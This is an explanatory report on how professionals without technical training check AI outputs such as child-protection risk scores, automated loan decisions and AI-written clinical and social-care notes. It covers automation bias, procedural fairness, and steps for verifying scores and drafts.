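# Checking AI outputs without technical expertise: frontline professionals and fair procedure at work

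## What is being checked, and what makes a procedure fair

Nurses, social workers, benefits caseworkers, recruiters and loan officers increasingly work with artificial intelligence (AI). Software estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate, ranks job applicants, drafts case notes, and approves or refuses loans. Employers often expect these workers to check the output before it reaches anyone else. Most of them have never studied how such systems work, and many would not be able to inspect one even if they had.

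In this report, frontline professionals are people who apply trained judgement directly to clients, patients, applicants or claimants and have no training in building AI systems. The tool is the AI system they use, and its output is whatever they receive from it, whether a score, advice, text or a finished decision. An override is a professional's decision against the output.

### Four kinds of output

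The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs of AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain each type of output, and professionals need to check something different for each type.

A risk score is a prediction, an estimate of an unknown value from known ones. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which sorted people into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers then chose between custody and rehabilitation. Such a score is hard to check against a single case. If someone with a low score reoffends, the score may still have been sound, because some low-risk people do reoffend.

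A recommendation proposes an action. The Commission's example is a recruitment system that suggests a candidate to hire, whom humans then evaluate. The recruiter can compare the output with the application and the job.

The Commission calls generated text "content". A typical example is a tool that turns a recording of a consultation into a draft note for the nurse to sign. One page of the note may contain thirty separate statements of fact, and a single false one can do harm even if the other twenty-nine are correct.

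Some professionals can only pass on a decision. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021), in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?*, studied such a case at a large bank, interviewing 53 of its employees and managers and 11 people at the software's vendor. The bank's loan consultants use a system that the researchers call CleverLoan for private loans of up to $100,000. A consultant types the customer's details into fixed fields and within minutes sees an approval or a rejection, which she cannot change. She must still deliver it to the customer and, according to the University of Passau, where two of the three researchers worked, justify it. The software gives her a script with a reason, such as too much existing debt, but she has no way to find out how the system arrived at it.

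HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, describes risk analysts in bank lending who receive a credit rating, because regulation requires one, but review each case themselves and make the final decision.

So the same industry can use the same sort of calculation as a score or as a verdict, depending on what staff may do with it. The Commission notes that a recommendation becomes a decision once it takes effect automatically. Something close to that can happen even when a person makes the final decision. Durham's officers, for example, had the final say but frequently followed HART. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a process is in effect automated when staff accept an output mainly because a machine produced it. It also cites an external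 audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed the tool in 95% of cases. That figure alone doesn't show that police deferred to the tool uncritically, because careful officers would also agree with a very good tool that often.

### Why an output can be hard to inspect

Technical expertise is knowledge of how the makers built, trained and tested the tool, while professional knowledge is knowledge of the field and the people in it. A loan officer knows that a roofer's income drops every winter and that the drop is no sign of trouble. But the officer needs technical expertise to determine whether the training data contained enough roofers for the model to learn that pattern.

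Official guidance emphasizes professional expertise. The EDPS holds that someone may need expertise in radiology or finance to effectively oversee a tool that reads MRI scans or scores mortgage applicants. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which EU institutions can use to assess themselves, asks that users be qualified in the relevant domain, learn the system's limits and likely failures, and get plain-language summaries of its logic, but does not ask them to read code. People with domain expertise do not always understand AI well, and the reverse is also true. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, a doctoral thesis on how specialists work with AI, reports an emerging gap between newer experts who are comfortable with AI but have little experience in their field, and older experts who have that experience but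 are less comfortable with AI.

Even a professional who wants to look inside the tool may fail. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), distinguished three reasons: the owner keeps the workings secret, the professional lacks the training to understand them, or the model is too complex for human reasoning to follow.

CleverLoan's decision rules are secret. European law requires them to be comprehensible and open to verification, and according to Strich and colleagues they are, but only a few people at the vendor know them, and the bank's own managers do not. After the refugee arrivals of 2015, the system found in repayment data that recent arrivals in Germany defaulted more often. With the approval of the vendor's management board, it began to refuse anyone who had lived in the country for less than six months. The consultants who turned people away under this rule could have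 understood it and formed an opinion on it without a degree in statistics, but they were never given the chance.

Lack of training is a different obstacle. Even if a vendor published all its code and technical reports, they wouldn't help a social worker, because understanding them takes specialist training.

The EDPS notes that even experts find the inner workings of large language models, the systems behind most generated text, difficult to interpret. Machine learning software adjusts its internal values until its outputs fit the training data, rather than following rules that people wrote, and large language models have billions of these values.

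A tool can be secret, unreadable to a layperson, too complex for its own makers to understand, or all three at once. Identifying the obstacle matters because the remedies have little in common. A contract clause or a court order can end secrecy. Training helps people who can't read the tool, as does a colleague who can translate. These remedies do little about complexity, which leaves the options of choosing a simpler model or judging the tool by how its outputs turn out over many cases. Judging it by outcomes depends more on careful records than on knowing how the tool works inside.

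### Trusting too much and trusting too little

A professional who checks outputs can go wrong in two opposite directions. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite available evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it, known from aviation and monitoring work: people act on wrong advice, and they overlook problems that the system failed to flag. A caseworker who reads no further because no warning appeared has relied on the tool just as much as one who acts on a false alarm. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for the British public sector, conclude from decades of research that automation bias affects experts as much as novices and seems to get worse as the automation gets better.

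Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's output even when it is better than one's own judgement. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) credits the term to Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) and lists several causes. People may overrate their own ability, remember an earlier mistake by the machine, be unable to see how it works, or have disliked automation from the start.

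Warnings about AI at work mostly concern people following incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment that measured both errors in the same people, using one sample from the United States Military Academy and another from the general public. Participants in both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, and the rate of rejecting correct advice was about 45% in each group. The experiment counted every failure to follow correct advice as aversion, regardless of the reason. That definition is broad enough to include a nurse who rejects a correct output because the chart gave her good reason to doubt it, although her decision is an error only in hindsight and involves no prejudice against machines.

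The professional needs to be able to tell right outputs from wrong ones and act on the difference, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance. A change of attitude alone will not produce this ability. A caseworker who becomes more sceptical of all outputs will catch more wrong ones but also reject more right ones, unless she gets better at telling them apart.

Human oversight means that people monitor a tool and can correct or stop it. Its purpose is to catch more errors than it adds. For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people in charge of oversight be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, to interpret its output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article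 does not name the opposite error, relying on the output too little.

The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues: the overseer needs a means to intervene, the information to judge the output, the authority to depart from it, and intentions that fit the role. The loan consultants at the bank had none of the first three. In its 2026 checklist, the EDPS also warns employers against buying a weak tool and counting on staff to catch its mistakes. If a system needs frequent human correction to avoid harm, the system is at fault, and the organisation should not deploy it until it is fixed.

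### What makes a procedure fair

Procedural fairness is fairness in how someone reaches a decision, rather than in the result. An applicant may deserve a rejection and still have a legitimate complaint about how the decision was made.

Psychologists began studying procedural fairness in the 1970s. Until then, they had mostly studied whether people thought they had received a fair share. As Bobocel and Gosse recount in *Procedural Justice* (2015), the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran simulated legal disputes in which they varied process control, the chance to present one's evidence, separately from control over the verdict. Participants preferred procedures that let them put their case, and thought them fairer, even when a third party fully controlled the outcome. A later experiment, *Decision control and process control effect procedural fairness*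 (1983), put 119 students in an apparent conflict with another participant. The students judged a procedure fairer when it gave them more say, whether or not its result was binding. Researchers have since repeated the finding many times, often calling it "voice", and have found that people accept even unwelcome outcomes more readily after being heard.

These findings are about perceived fairness, so an employer could listen to everyone, ignore what they said and still be rated as fair for a while. Thibaut and Walker thought people want a say because it gives them some indirect influence on the result. On that view, a hearing that cannot change the result would seem fair only until people noticed that it couldn't.

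In 1980 another social psychologist, Gerald Leventhal, proposed a fuller standard, with six rules by which people judge a procedure. Under these rules, a procedure should be consistent, treating everyone the same way, and doing so over time. It should suppress bias by keeping self-interest and fixed preconceptions out of the decision. It should be accurate, basing decisions on as much good information and informed opinion as possible. It should be correctable, with opportunities to change or reverse a wrong decision. It should be representative, reflecting the concerns of all the groups and individuals the decision affects, and ethical, fitting the moral standards people hold.

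Most of this was informed guesswork when Leventhal wrote it, but later studies supported much of it. When Jerald Greenberg asked managers in 1986 what had made their own performance reviews fair or unfair, they mentioned consistent standards and the ability to appeal, as well as two-way communication, which is not on Leventhal's list. Leventhal did not expect the rules to matter equally in every situation, and they can conflict. For example, the bank brought in CleverLoan partly because its consultants judged similar customers differently. Decisions became more consistent, but consultants could no longer correct the wrong ones.

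Zerilli and colleagues explain that British administrative law forbids public officials to "fetter" their discretion, for instance by following a policy without considering the case in front of them. They argue that unthinking reliance on an algorithm probably breaks the same principle. If they are right, automation bias can make a decision unlawful even when the output was correct. Courts have had little occasion to test this argument, and fairness questions arising from automation bias had not yet become a major concern in the six countries whose law they examined.

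### Who is owed a fair procedure

Both the people whose cases the organisation decides, such as patients, claimants, job applicants and borrowers, and the organisation's own employees have a claim to a fair procedure. Some employees must use the tool and answer for what they do with its output. Others are themselves the subject of an output, when an employer scores their performance or screens them for promotion. An employee can also be in both positions. For example, a recruiter might rank applicants with one tool and have her own work rated by another.

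The two claims are hard to separate in practice. At the bank, consultants could enter only what the fixed fields allowed. A customer could give the consultant an unusual but good explanation for an overdraft, but the customer had no effective say because the consultant had no way to enter it.

The interests of claimants and caseworkers can also differ. Claimants benefit when a caseworker is free to depart from a bad output, but the caseworker takes the risk of doing so and may reasonably want protection from reprisal first.

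Judging whether the repayment data supported the six-month residence rule takes technical expertise. But any loan consultant could have discussed whether it was right to refuse a newly arrived surgeon with a permanent contract, if someone had told the consultants that the rule existed. Most scrutiny of AI outputs involves both kinds of question. Which parts of it need technical expertise, and what does an organisation owe to people who lack it?

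## Checking a score or recommendation against the case

A professional without technical expertise can check much of a score if she follows the right steps in order. She first forms her own view of the case. She then confirms the facts that went into the score, lists what the tool had no data on, and asks whether the score predicts what she has to decide. She compares the score with her own view last.

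The best evidence on checking a score against the case comes from child-protection hotlines in the United States. When a teacher, doctor or neighbour reports suspected abuse or neglect (a "referral"), staff decide whether to send an investigator. Several counties give their staff a score from 1 to 20, usually based on how likely the agency is to remove the child from home within two years. A missed case can leave a child in danger, and a needless investigation burdens and stigmatises a family.

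### The steps, and the expertise they need

Forming a view first takes no technical expertise. The professional reads or hears the case and settles on a provisional answer with a reason, preferably in writing, so that she can compare it with the output. A recruiter, for example, can read an application and form a view before she looks at whom the tool recommends. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) describes how Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, built this order into its software, which showed hotline screeners a score only after they had entered and submitted the details of the call. People who form a view first may still rely too much on the tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) reviews experiments that asked people for their own decision first, and the results were mixed.

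To confirm the facts, a caseworker needs a plain-language list of what the tool uses and access to the underlying records. She doesn't need to know how the tool weighs each item. She can then check that the file belongs to the right family, that the dates are right, and that a zero means nothing happened rather than that a search failed. Sometimes she will know how reliable an entry is because she made it. For *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) spent two years observing an agency where caseworkers collected the information about families and entered it into the algorithms themselves.

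Without the list, people guess which information the tool uses. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of staff meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. Staff expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool did not use criminal records.

The same list shows what the tool had no data on, and the rest of the check requires professional knowledge. The biggest omission from these scores is the call itself. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial of one such tool in another Colorado county. The tool used several hundred facts, mostly about the family's past contact with child protection. The developers could not use the text of new referrals because it never reached the state's servers.

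A fact that the tool left out can be a good reason to depart from the score, but a fact it has already used is a much weaker reason. If a caseworker sees a score of 17 and then raises her own estimate further because of the family's six earlier reports, she has probably counted those reports twice.

Next she asks whether the tool predicts the thing she is deciding. Before the Colorado trial began, staff practised this with examples. A child with no history gets a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. The agency should not investigate a new allegation that doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, even if the child has a long history and so probably a high score. Managers can get this wrong too. The first version of Allegheny's tool also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county's human services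 department (2024) explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* that later versions dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect.

Anyone who knows the job can compare a one-sentence definition of the prediction with the legal test. But it takes data and a trained analyst to work out whether removals are a distorted measure of danger, for instance because the agency used to remove children more readily from some neighbourhoods than from others.

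The scale needs a plain explanation too. In the Colorado trial, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal within two years, and a score of 20 meant a 48% chance. Someone who reads 15 out of 20 as a 75% chance overestimates the risk by about five times. The screen displayed the percentages, but staff appear to have discussed only the scores.

When she compares her judgment with the tool's score, agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because both may rest on the same old case file. If they disagree, she looks for a fact that explains the difference. The tool may have lacked that fact or had it wrong, or she may have overlooked it. If she can't find one, she should take the score seriously, because statistical predictions have often been more accurate than expert ones, and a tool can pick up patterns across far more cases than one person will ever see.

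### A low score and a worrying call

In an invented referral with a score of 2, a school nurse calls about a six-year-old who has come in hungry and exhausted three days running. He told her that his grandmother went into hospital last week and that he sleeps alone in the flat while his father works nights.

The caseworker has listened to the call before opening the score. She provisionally decides to investigate, because a six-year-old is alone at night. She then looks up the family and finds the right father at the right address, with no earlier reports, so the low score doesn't come from a failed search. The tool had no data on the nurse's account, the grandmother's illness or the father's shifts. It estimates the chance of removal within two years for families with similar records, whereas the caseworker must decide whether this boy is safe tonight.

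Her view and the score do not conflict, because a 2 is a reasonable estimate for a family with no history, and everything worrying about this family happened in the past week. She sends an investigator and writes down the fact that led her to do so.

Suppose instead that the nurse says only that the boy seems tired, and the caseworker wants to investigate because she has a bad feeling about the address. She can't point to a fact that the score omitted, so the low score should make her ask what her feeling is based on. She might call the nurse back with two or three questions. If the nurse says that the boy sleeps alone, the caseworker then has a fact that the score omitted.

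### The fault in Allegheny County

Allegheny County introduced its tool in August 2016. The tool predicted two outcomes for each child, removal from home and a further report, and screeners saw the highest score for any child in the referral. If the removal score reached 18, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close the referral without an investigation.

Until February 2019, a fault that the screeners did not know about distorted some of the scores. Certain database queries wrongly returned zero, so a parent with several earlier reports could be counted as having none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were usually too low.

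De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in an earlier paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores with the correct inputs and compared them with what screeners had seen and done in 11,802 referrals. Screeners acted very differently depending on whether the displayed score was right. When it was between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator in almost 60% of cases where it should have been higher, compared with about 30% where it was correct or too high. Later outcomes supported their decisions. After investigating, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families with understated scores in that range, compared with 15% of the others.

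Screeners could respond this way because they had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct history. Those who had worked there before the tool arrived were also used to reading the records without a score.

Screeners could have produced this result without spotting any errors, though it is sometimes taken to show that people can spot a machine's mistakes. Fogliato and colleagues warn that the fault did not occur at random. A wrong zero changes the score only of a family that has something on record, so a screener who read the file and barely glanced at the score would also have investigated more of those families, without suspecting a mistake. In either case, the children's protection came from the screeners' access to the call and the file. That matters a good deal to an employer, because the protection would disappear if screeners lost that access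 or the time to use it. The whole job, from taking a call to finishing the report for the supervisor, took 25 to 35 minutes on average.

Screeners were much worse at correcting for scores that were too high than for scores that were too low. Among referrals with the same displayed score and similar characteristics, Cheng and Chouldechova found that an understated score raised the chance of an investigation by about 12 percentage points, while an overstated one lowered it by less than 4. They suggest that staff may worry more about missing an endangered child than about visiting a family needlessly. Fogliato and colleagues found a slight tendency towards automation bias in cases where closing a referral required a supervisor's approval, so that rule may also have contributed.

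De-Arteaga and colleagues had wondered whether screeners who had never worked without the tool's score would manage as well as those who had. Cheng and Chouldechova found that new, long-serving and temporary screeners all compensated for understated scores to about the same degree.

### Why staff seldom changed their decisions

In Douglas County, by contrast, teams of caseworkers reviewed the family's history and the new report, discussed them, and reached a view before opening the score. Eiermann and colleagues had transcripts covering 207 referrals, a randomly chosen subset of which came with scores. They found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In both, the team had decided against a separate investigation and reconsidered after seeing a high score (16 in one case, 20 in the other). Across the scored referrals, they found no significant link between the score and the decision.

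Teams treated a score differently depending on whether it fitted the decision they had already made. If it did, they noted that and moved on, and no one in the transcripts questioned a score that agreed with them. Teams found scores in the middle of the range unhelpful, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their decision, they explained it away by saying that it gave too much weight to the past or to a parent's drinking, or that it left out something they knew about the family.

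Many of these explanations were sound. The tool did leave out the new report, and a team that knows a family is already seeing a social worker has good reason to discount a score of 19. But people who look for a tool's weaknesses only when they dislike its score will nearly always find one. A low score for a family with no record reflects the lack of a record, whether or not the team wanted to close the referral. Forming a view first protects a professional from drifting towards the score, but it also gives her a position to defend. She can guard against that by asking every time what information the tool lacked, even when the score matches her view, and by deciding before she opens the score what result would make her reconsider.

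The transcripts come from one county shortly after it began using the tool, which it has since updated. The caseworkers knew they were being recorded. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted that they hadn't read the materials or didn't know which records the tool used. Under those conditions, they could hardly tell whether a reason for discounting a score was good or just convenient.

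Elsewhere in Colorado, scores of this kind seem to have done some good. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, which covered 4,681 children, a team member read the caller's account aloud before anyone opened the score. Injury-related hospital admissions were 21% lower among children whose teams could see scores than among the other children. A combined measure of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also fell, though the drop only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. Staff notes suggest that, with the family's history already summed up in a number, teams talked more about what the number left out, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed. They did not simply investigate the high scorers. It may have helped that these staff knew what went into the score, which many in Douglas County did not, but nobody has tested this directly. Staff in Douglas County may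 also have benefited in ways too small to show up in 207 referrals.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied another large county in the western United States, where teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They report that the score led to slightly fewer investigations of low-risk referrals and that its influence faded over time. The evidence is weak because their account is inconsistent. They say their main method was to compare morning and afternoon meetings before and after the tool arrived, then say that unreliable time stamps ruled out such a comparison. They also describe the effect on low-risk referrals as a decrease in some passages and an increase in another.

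Haim and Vaithianathan explain that the tool, by design, uses nothing from the current referral. The legal test in that county is whether a child is at imminent risk of serious abuse or neglect, while the tool predicts removal from home within two years. Haim and Vaithianathan calculate that decisions based on the score would have predicted removals better than the staff's decisions did. But the staff's job was to apply the legal test, not to predict removals, and a team that investigated a frightening one-off incident was right to do so even if the child never left home. Haim and Vaithianathan accept that a tool with no information about the allegation gives an agency no legal grounds to act.

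### How the check fails

The check works badly when the professional sees the score first. Cheng and Chouldechova point to laboratory research in which people moved their predictions towards a machine's advice, and they suggest this as one reason why overstated scores were so hard to disregard. In the invented referral, a caseworker who starts from a score of 2 may take the nurse's account to describe a decent family having a bad week. She now weighs each fact against a score that took none of them into account. A colleague who hasn't seen the score can help by reading the referral.

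The check fails completely when she has no evidence of her own. If the hotline passes on only the score and the label "neglect", she can't tell whether a failed search produced the 2. The check also fails, less visibly, when her only source is the database the tool used. She may check every entry with care and still repeat the database's errors.

Some tools hide some of the evidence a professional needs to check their output. A recruiter who receives only the top ten of four hundred applications can read those ten and disagree with their order, but she can't notice a good candidate ranked 212th unless she is allowed to open the rest, or at least a small random sample of them.

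### Judging the tool as a layperson judges an expert

When the details of a case can't show whether a score or recommendation is right, the professional has to decide how far to trust the tool. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree about something she can't judge herself. He named five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and whether other experts agree with them. All five apply at least partly to AI tools, some more than others.

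Of the ways to judge an expert, weighing arguments is the hardest to apply to an AI score. Goldman observed that a layperson who can't follow the technical points can still watch how each expert handles the other's objections. A score shown alone gives a professional no arguments or replies to compare. *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that designers of medical AI should let practitioners see how a model arrives at its recommendations, so that they can engage with it critically and decide whether to keep or change their own judgement. Some tools display reasons beside the score, but those reasons can mislead as well as inform.

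Professionals can also try to work out the missing argument themselves. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital who used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and assess the age of children's bones. In all three, the tool's result often differed from the radiologist's first judgement and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain. Only the lung radiologists regularly used the results in their final judgements. When a result differed from their own judgement, they went back to the scan and tried to relate what they saw to what the tool might have detected. This took extra time in each disputed case. Radiologists in the other two departments did not question the tool in this way and did not use its results in their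 final decisions.

The research describes how the radiologists worked but does not establish that the lung department made better diagnoses. The lung radiologists could question an opaque tool because they had the scan, the skill to read it again, and enough time to do so. A caseworker with a closed file and twelve minutes per referral, the average in Douglas County, is much less able to question one.

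Agreement, even among human experts, is weaker evidence than it seems. Goldman pointed out that followers who repeat whatever their leader believes add nothing to the leader's opinion. Much the same is true of two tools trained on the same records, or of a colleague who saw the score before giving her view. Agreement means more when it comes from someone who relied on different information, such as the family's doctor or a teacher.

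A tool can have credentials of a sort, such as a regulator's approval or an outside evaluation. A nurse can ask about these without understanding the statistics behind them, but she should ask exactly what they cover. Unlike a doctor's licence, which belongs to a person who can notice an unfamiliar case and call for help, an approval or evaluation covers a particular version of a tool, used for a particular purpose on particular kinds of people. The developers of the Douglas County tool trained it on records from the Denver area that excluded Douglas County. The tool may still work for local families, but staff have good reason to ask whether anyone has checked.

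The people who build, sell and buy a tool have their own interests. A loan consultant can ask who set the software's cutoff for refusing a customer, and whether that person gains more from avoiding bad loans than from making good ones. The same question applies to research on these tools. Vaithianathan's centre in Auckland helped to build several of the child-protection scores, while Eiermann and colleagues had no part in developing the one they studied. Readers should know about the centre's role, but it is no reason to dismiss the work of Haim and Vaithianathan, whose findings are modest anyway.

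Of the ways laypeople can judge experts, checking their track record carries over best to AI tools. In Goldman's example, a layperson who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the predicted eclipse takes place. A tool makes the same kind of prediction thousands of times, so someone can count how often it was right, provided the organisation finds out what happened afterwards. With hotline referrals it often doesn't, because when staff decide not to investigate, nobody visits to see whether the low score was right, and many families never hear that anyone reported them.

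## Checking notes, summaries and advice written by AI

Hotline staff may never learn whether a low score was right. A social worker who gets an AI-written note of a home visit is in a better position to judge its accuracy, because she was there. She can check it against her memory, her own notes and the recording without technical expertise. Checking is still hard, though, because a note, unlike a score, contains dozens of statements.

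The tools that write these notes turn recorded speech into text, and then a large language model writes a note or summary from that text. Health staff call these tools AI scribes, and social workers usually call them transcription tools. The software can get words wrong when it transcribes speech. *For the record*, a 2026 review of these tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that writing the note takes judgement, because the model has to select what matters and leave out the rest.

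### Four ways a note goes wrong

AI-written notes sometimes contain things that never happened. In one test consultation, a clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace instead. The AI scribe's note said the splint had been applied. Sebastian Fox and colleagues found this error when they ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, according to SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026). Similar errors have occurred with real patients. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, describes a warning from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. In one case, a scribe recorded a doctor telling a patient to continue their Prozac, which that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

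An omission can be as small as one word. Another patient in the Healthwatch warning was told they had demyelination, a form of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The test result had read "null demyelination", but the scribe left out "null".

A note can also be accurate in every line but emphasize the wrong things. Social workers have found notes that focused on the weather or the family's pets when the point of the conversation was that a child's parents were having intense arguments at home.

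The last kind of error is a change of voice. Suppose a girl says, "I hide in the bathroom when Dad shouts," and the note reads, "The child reports exposure to parental conflict." The note is true, but it leaves out her fear and the detail about the bathroom, which a colleague might have asked about. These records also last, and adults who were in care as children sometimes read their files.

Fluent wording hides all four. Some errors are still obvious. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a cardiology clinic where a Dutch-language scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, "plant care". But the clinic also found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft, after a patient had talked about their history of cancer. That line would look normal in a medical letter, and a busy cardiologist could easily sign it. An AI-written note is equally polished whether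 it is right or wrong, so readers can't judge from its appearance how carefully to check it, as they usually can with a rushed handwritten note.

### How often notes are wrong

Published error rates depend heavily on what researchers count. Some studies count only factual inaccuracies, while others include omissions and clinical inconsistencies. *Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of AI scribes, mentions studies with rates of hallucination (made-up content) of around 1–3%.

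It also matters whether the error rate is per statement or per note, because a low rate per statement can still leave errors in many notes. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound on simulated medication histories. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 entries wrong, or 2%. If a note has thirty entries and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, about 45% of notes will contain at least one error. This assumes that errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster in difficult recordings, which would leave more notes free of errors. Nine of the 46 errors were wrong dates of birth, and another recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

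Notes that people write themselves are not perfect either. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, one in each pair written by a clinician and the other by AI. The clinicians' notes scored slightly higher for accuracy (4.83 out of 5 against 4.67), and the AI's scored higher for thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94). With only 18 pairs, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Still, a professional who stops using the tool because it sometimes invents things may leave more out of her notes.

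These figures are of limited use to an employer choosing a product. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* tested six products for primary care in 2025 and found omissions in all six, but did not name them. Fox and colleagues did not name their three products either. The cardiology clinic named its tool, Epic Ambient AI, but gave examples rather than an error rate. Results also go out of date quickly. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers a pilot from July and August 2024, and developers have replaced the leading language models of that summer several times since.

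There seems to be no published figure for the share of errors that reviewers catch. In the 2024 pilot, doctors used the scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of their own notes for errors. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) also relied on clinicians to audit their own notes, and found that hallucinations and omissions were infrequent. But a doctor who overlooks an invented symptom when signing a note may well overlook it again in an audit, so such counts are probably too low.

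### What social workers do with the drafts

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute on AI and society, looked at how social workers check these notes in *Scribe and prejudice?*, published in February 2026. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. Oliver Bruff, one of the authors, presented the findings in a webinar, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

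Most of the social workers liked the tools. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Some were working roughly nine to five for the first time in years. Many also felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to type.

Even the enthusiasts had found errors. One social worker's draft referred to symptoms of suicidal ideation, which nobody had mentioned in the conversation. She caught the error before the note went into the council's system. If she had missed it, a colleague might have planned the person's care around a risk that didn't exist, or a court might have relied on the note.

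The interviewees differed widely on how much checking a draft needs. Some went through every line and took so long that they saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors and then pasted the text into the record. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an English organisation that advises on social care law, some saw "loads and loads of risks", while others thought the main risk was forgetting to press record. Social workers accept full responsibility for the text, but nobody has settled what a proper check involves. In August, the Social Care Institute for Excellence brought together 54 people from local authorities. Lacey (2026), in *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, reports that contributors were still asking what meaningful review looks like in a busy workplace.

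None of the social workers thought errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. Presumably some of those colleagues were just as confident about their own checking. A few dozen interviews aren't enough to estimate how many errors get through, but they suggest that a worker's confidence in her checking is poor evidence that it works.

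Most councils have evaluated the tools for efficiency rather than for their effect on people who receive care, according to the report's findings listed in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. They measure hours saved, assessments completed and the length of waiting lists. Bruff thinks this is understandable, since councils often bought the tools to cope with a shortage of staff and had to show a saving. A few better-funded councils carried out thorough evaluations and involved people with experience of care. In an article also called *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026), an associate director at the institute, writes that the notes may turn out to be as good as those of an overstretched social worker, or better. Without independent comparisons, buyers can't tell which tools reach that standard.

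### How to check a note

The professional should start the check before opening the draft, by writing down the three or four things that mattered most in the meeting, including anything about risk. This takes a minute or two and is her best protection against omissions, because she can't find a missing fact by rereading the draft.

Then she opens the draft and checks the names, dates, drugs and doses. These are quick to verify, and plausible errors in them are easy to miss. In the simulated medication histories, for instance, the scribe recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg.

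Statements about risk deserve the most time. Whenever the note mentions self-harm, violence, abuse or neglect, she listens to that part of the recording. She does the same for important negatives, such as "no allergies" or "no thoughts of suicide", because one dropped or added word reverses them. If the note quotes someone, she plays back the words. She also checks who each statement comes from. Lacey reports a concern that notes blur the distinction between what the person said, what the AI inferred and what the practitioner concluded. "Mother is struggling to cope" could be any of these, and the note should make clear which.

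The transcript helps people find passages in the recording but is a poor substitute for it, because the software wrote the transcript too. A summary can match its transcript and still repeat a wrong word from it. CASCAIDr notes that the tools have made such mistakes especially with accents and dialects. A good transcript also does not guarantee a good note. Of the six primary-care scribes, one earned an "excellent" for its transcript but only a "good" for its note, and two had the opposite result.

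Next she compares the draft with her list and adds whatever is missing. Some missing details will be ones no microphone could pick up, such as an empty fridge, or a boy who went quiet when his stepfather came in. The tool may also have caught something she missed. Joung, Nam and colleagues gave an AI scribe to four social workers in South Korea for two weeks (*Making Visible, Making Invisible*), and the workers reported that it brought up information they had missed in interviews.

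The person the note is about should see it and have a chance to correct it. Patients often notice errors, according to Healthwatch England. They know what they said and which medicines they take, but they are much less likely to know what a test result should have been, so the professional still needs to check the note.

People must know that a note exists and how it was written before they can correct it. One patient quoted in Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) said, "I had no idea it was even being used". Under NHS guidance, staff should tell patients at the start of the session that they are using an AI scribe.

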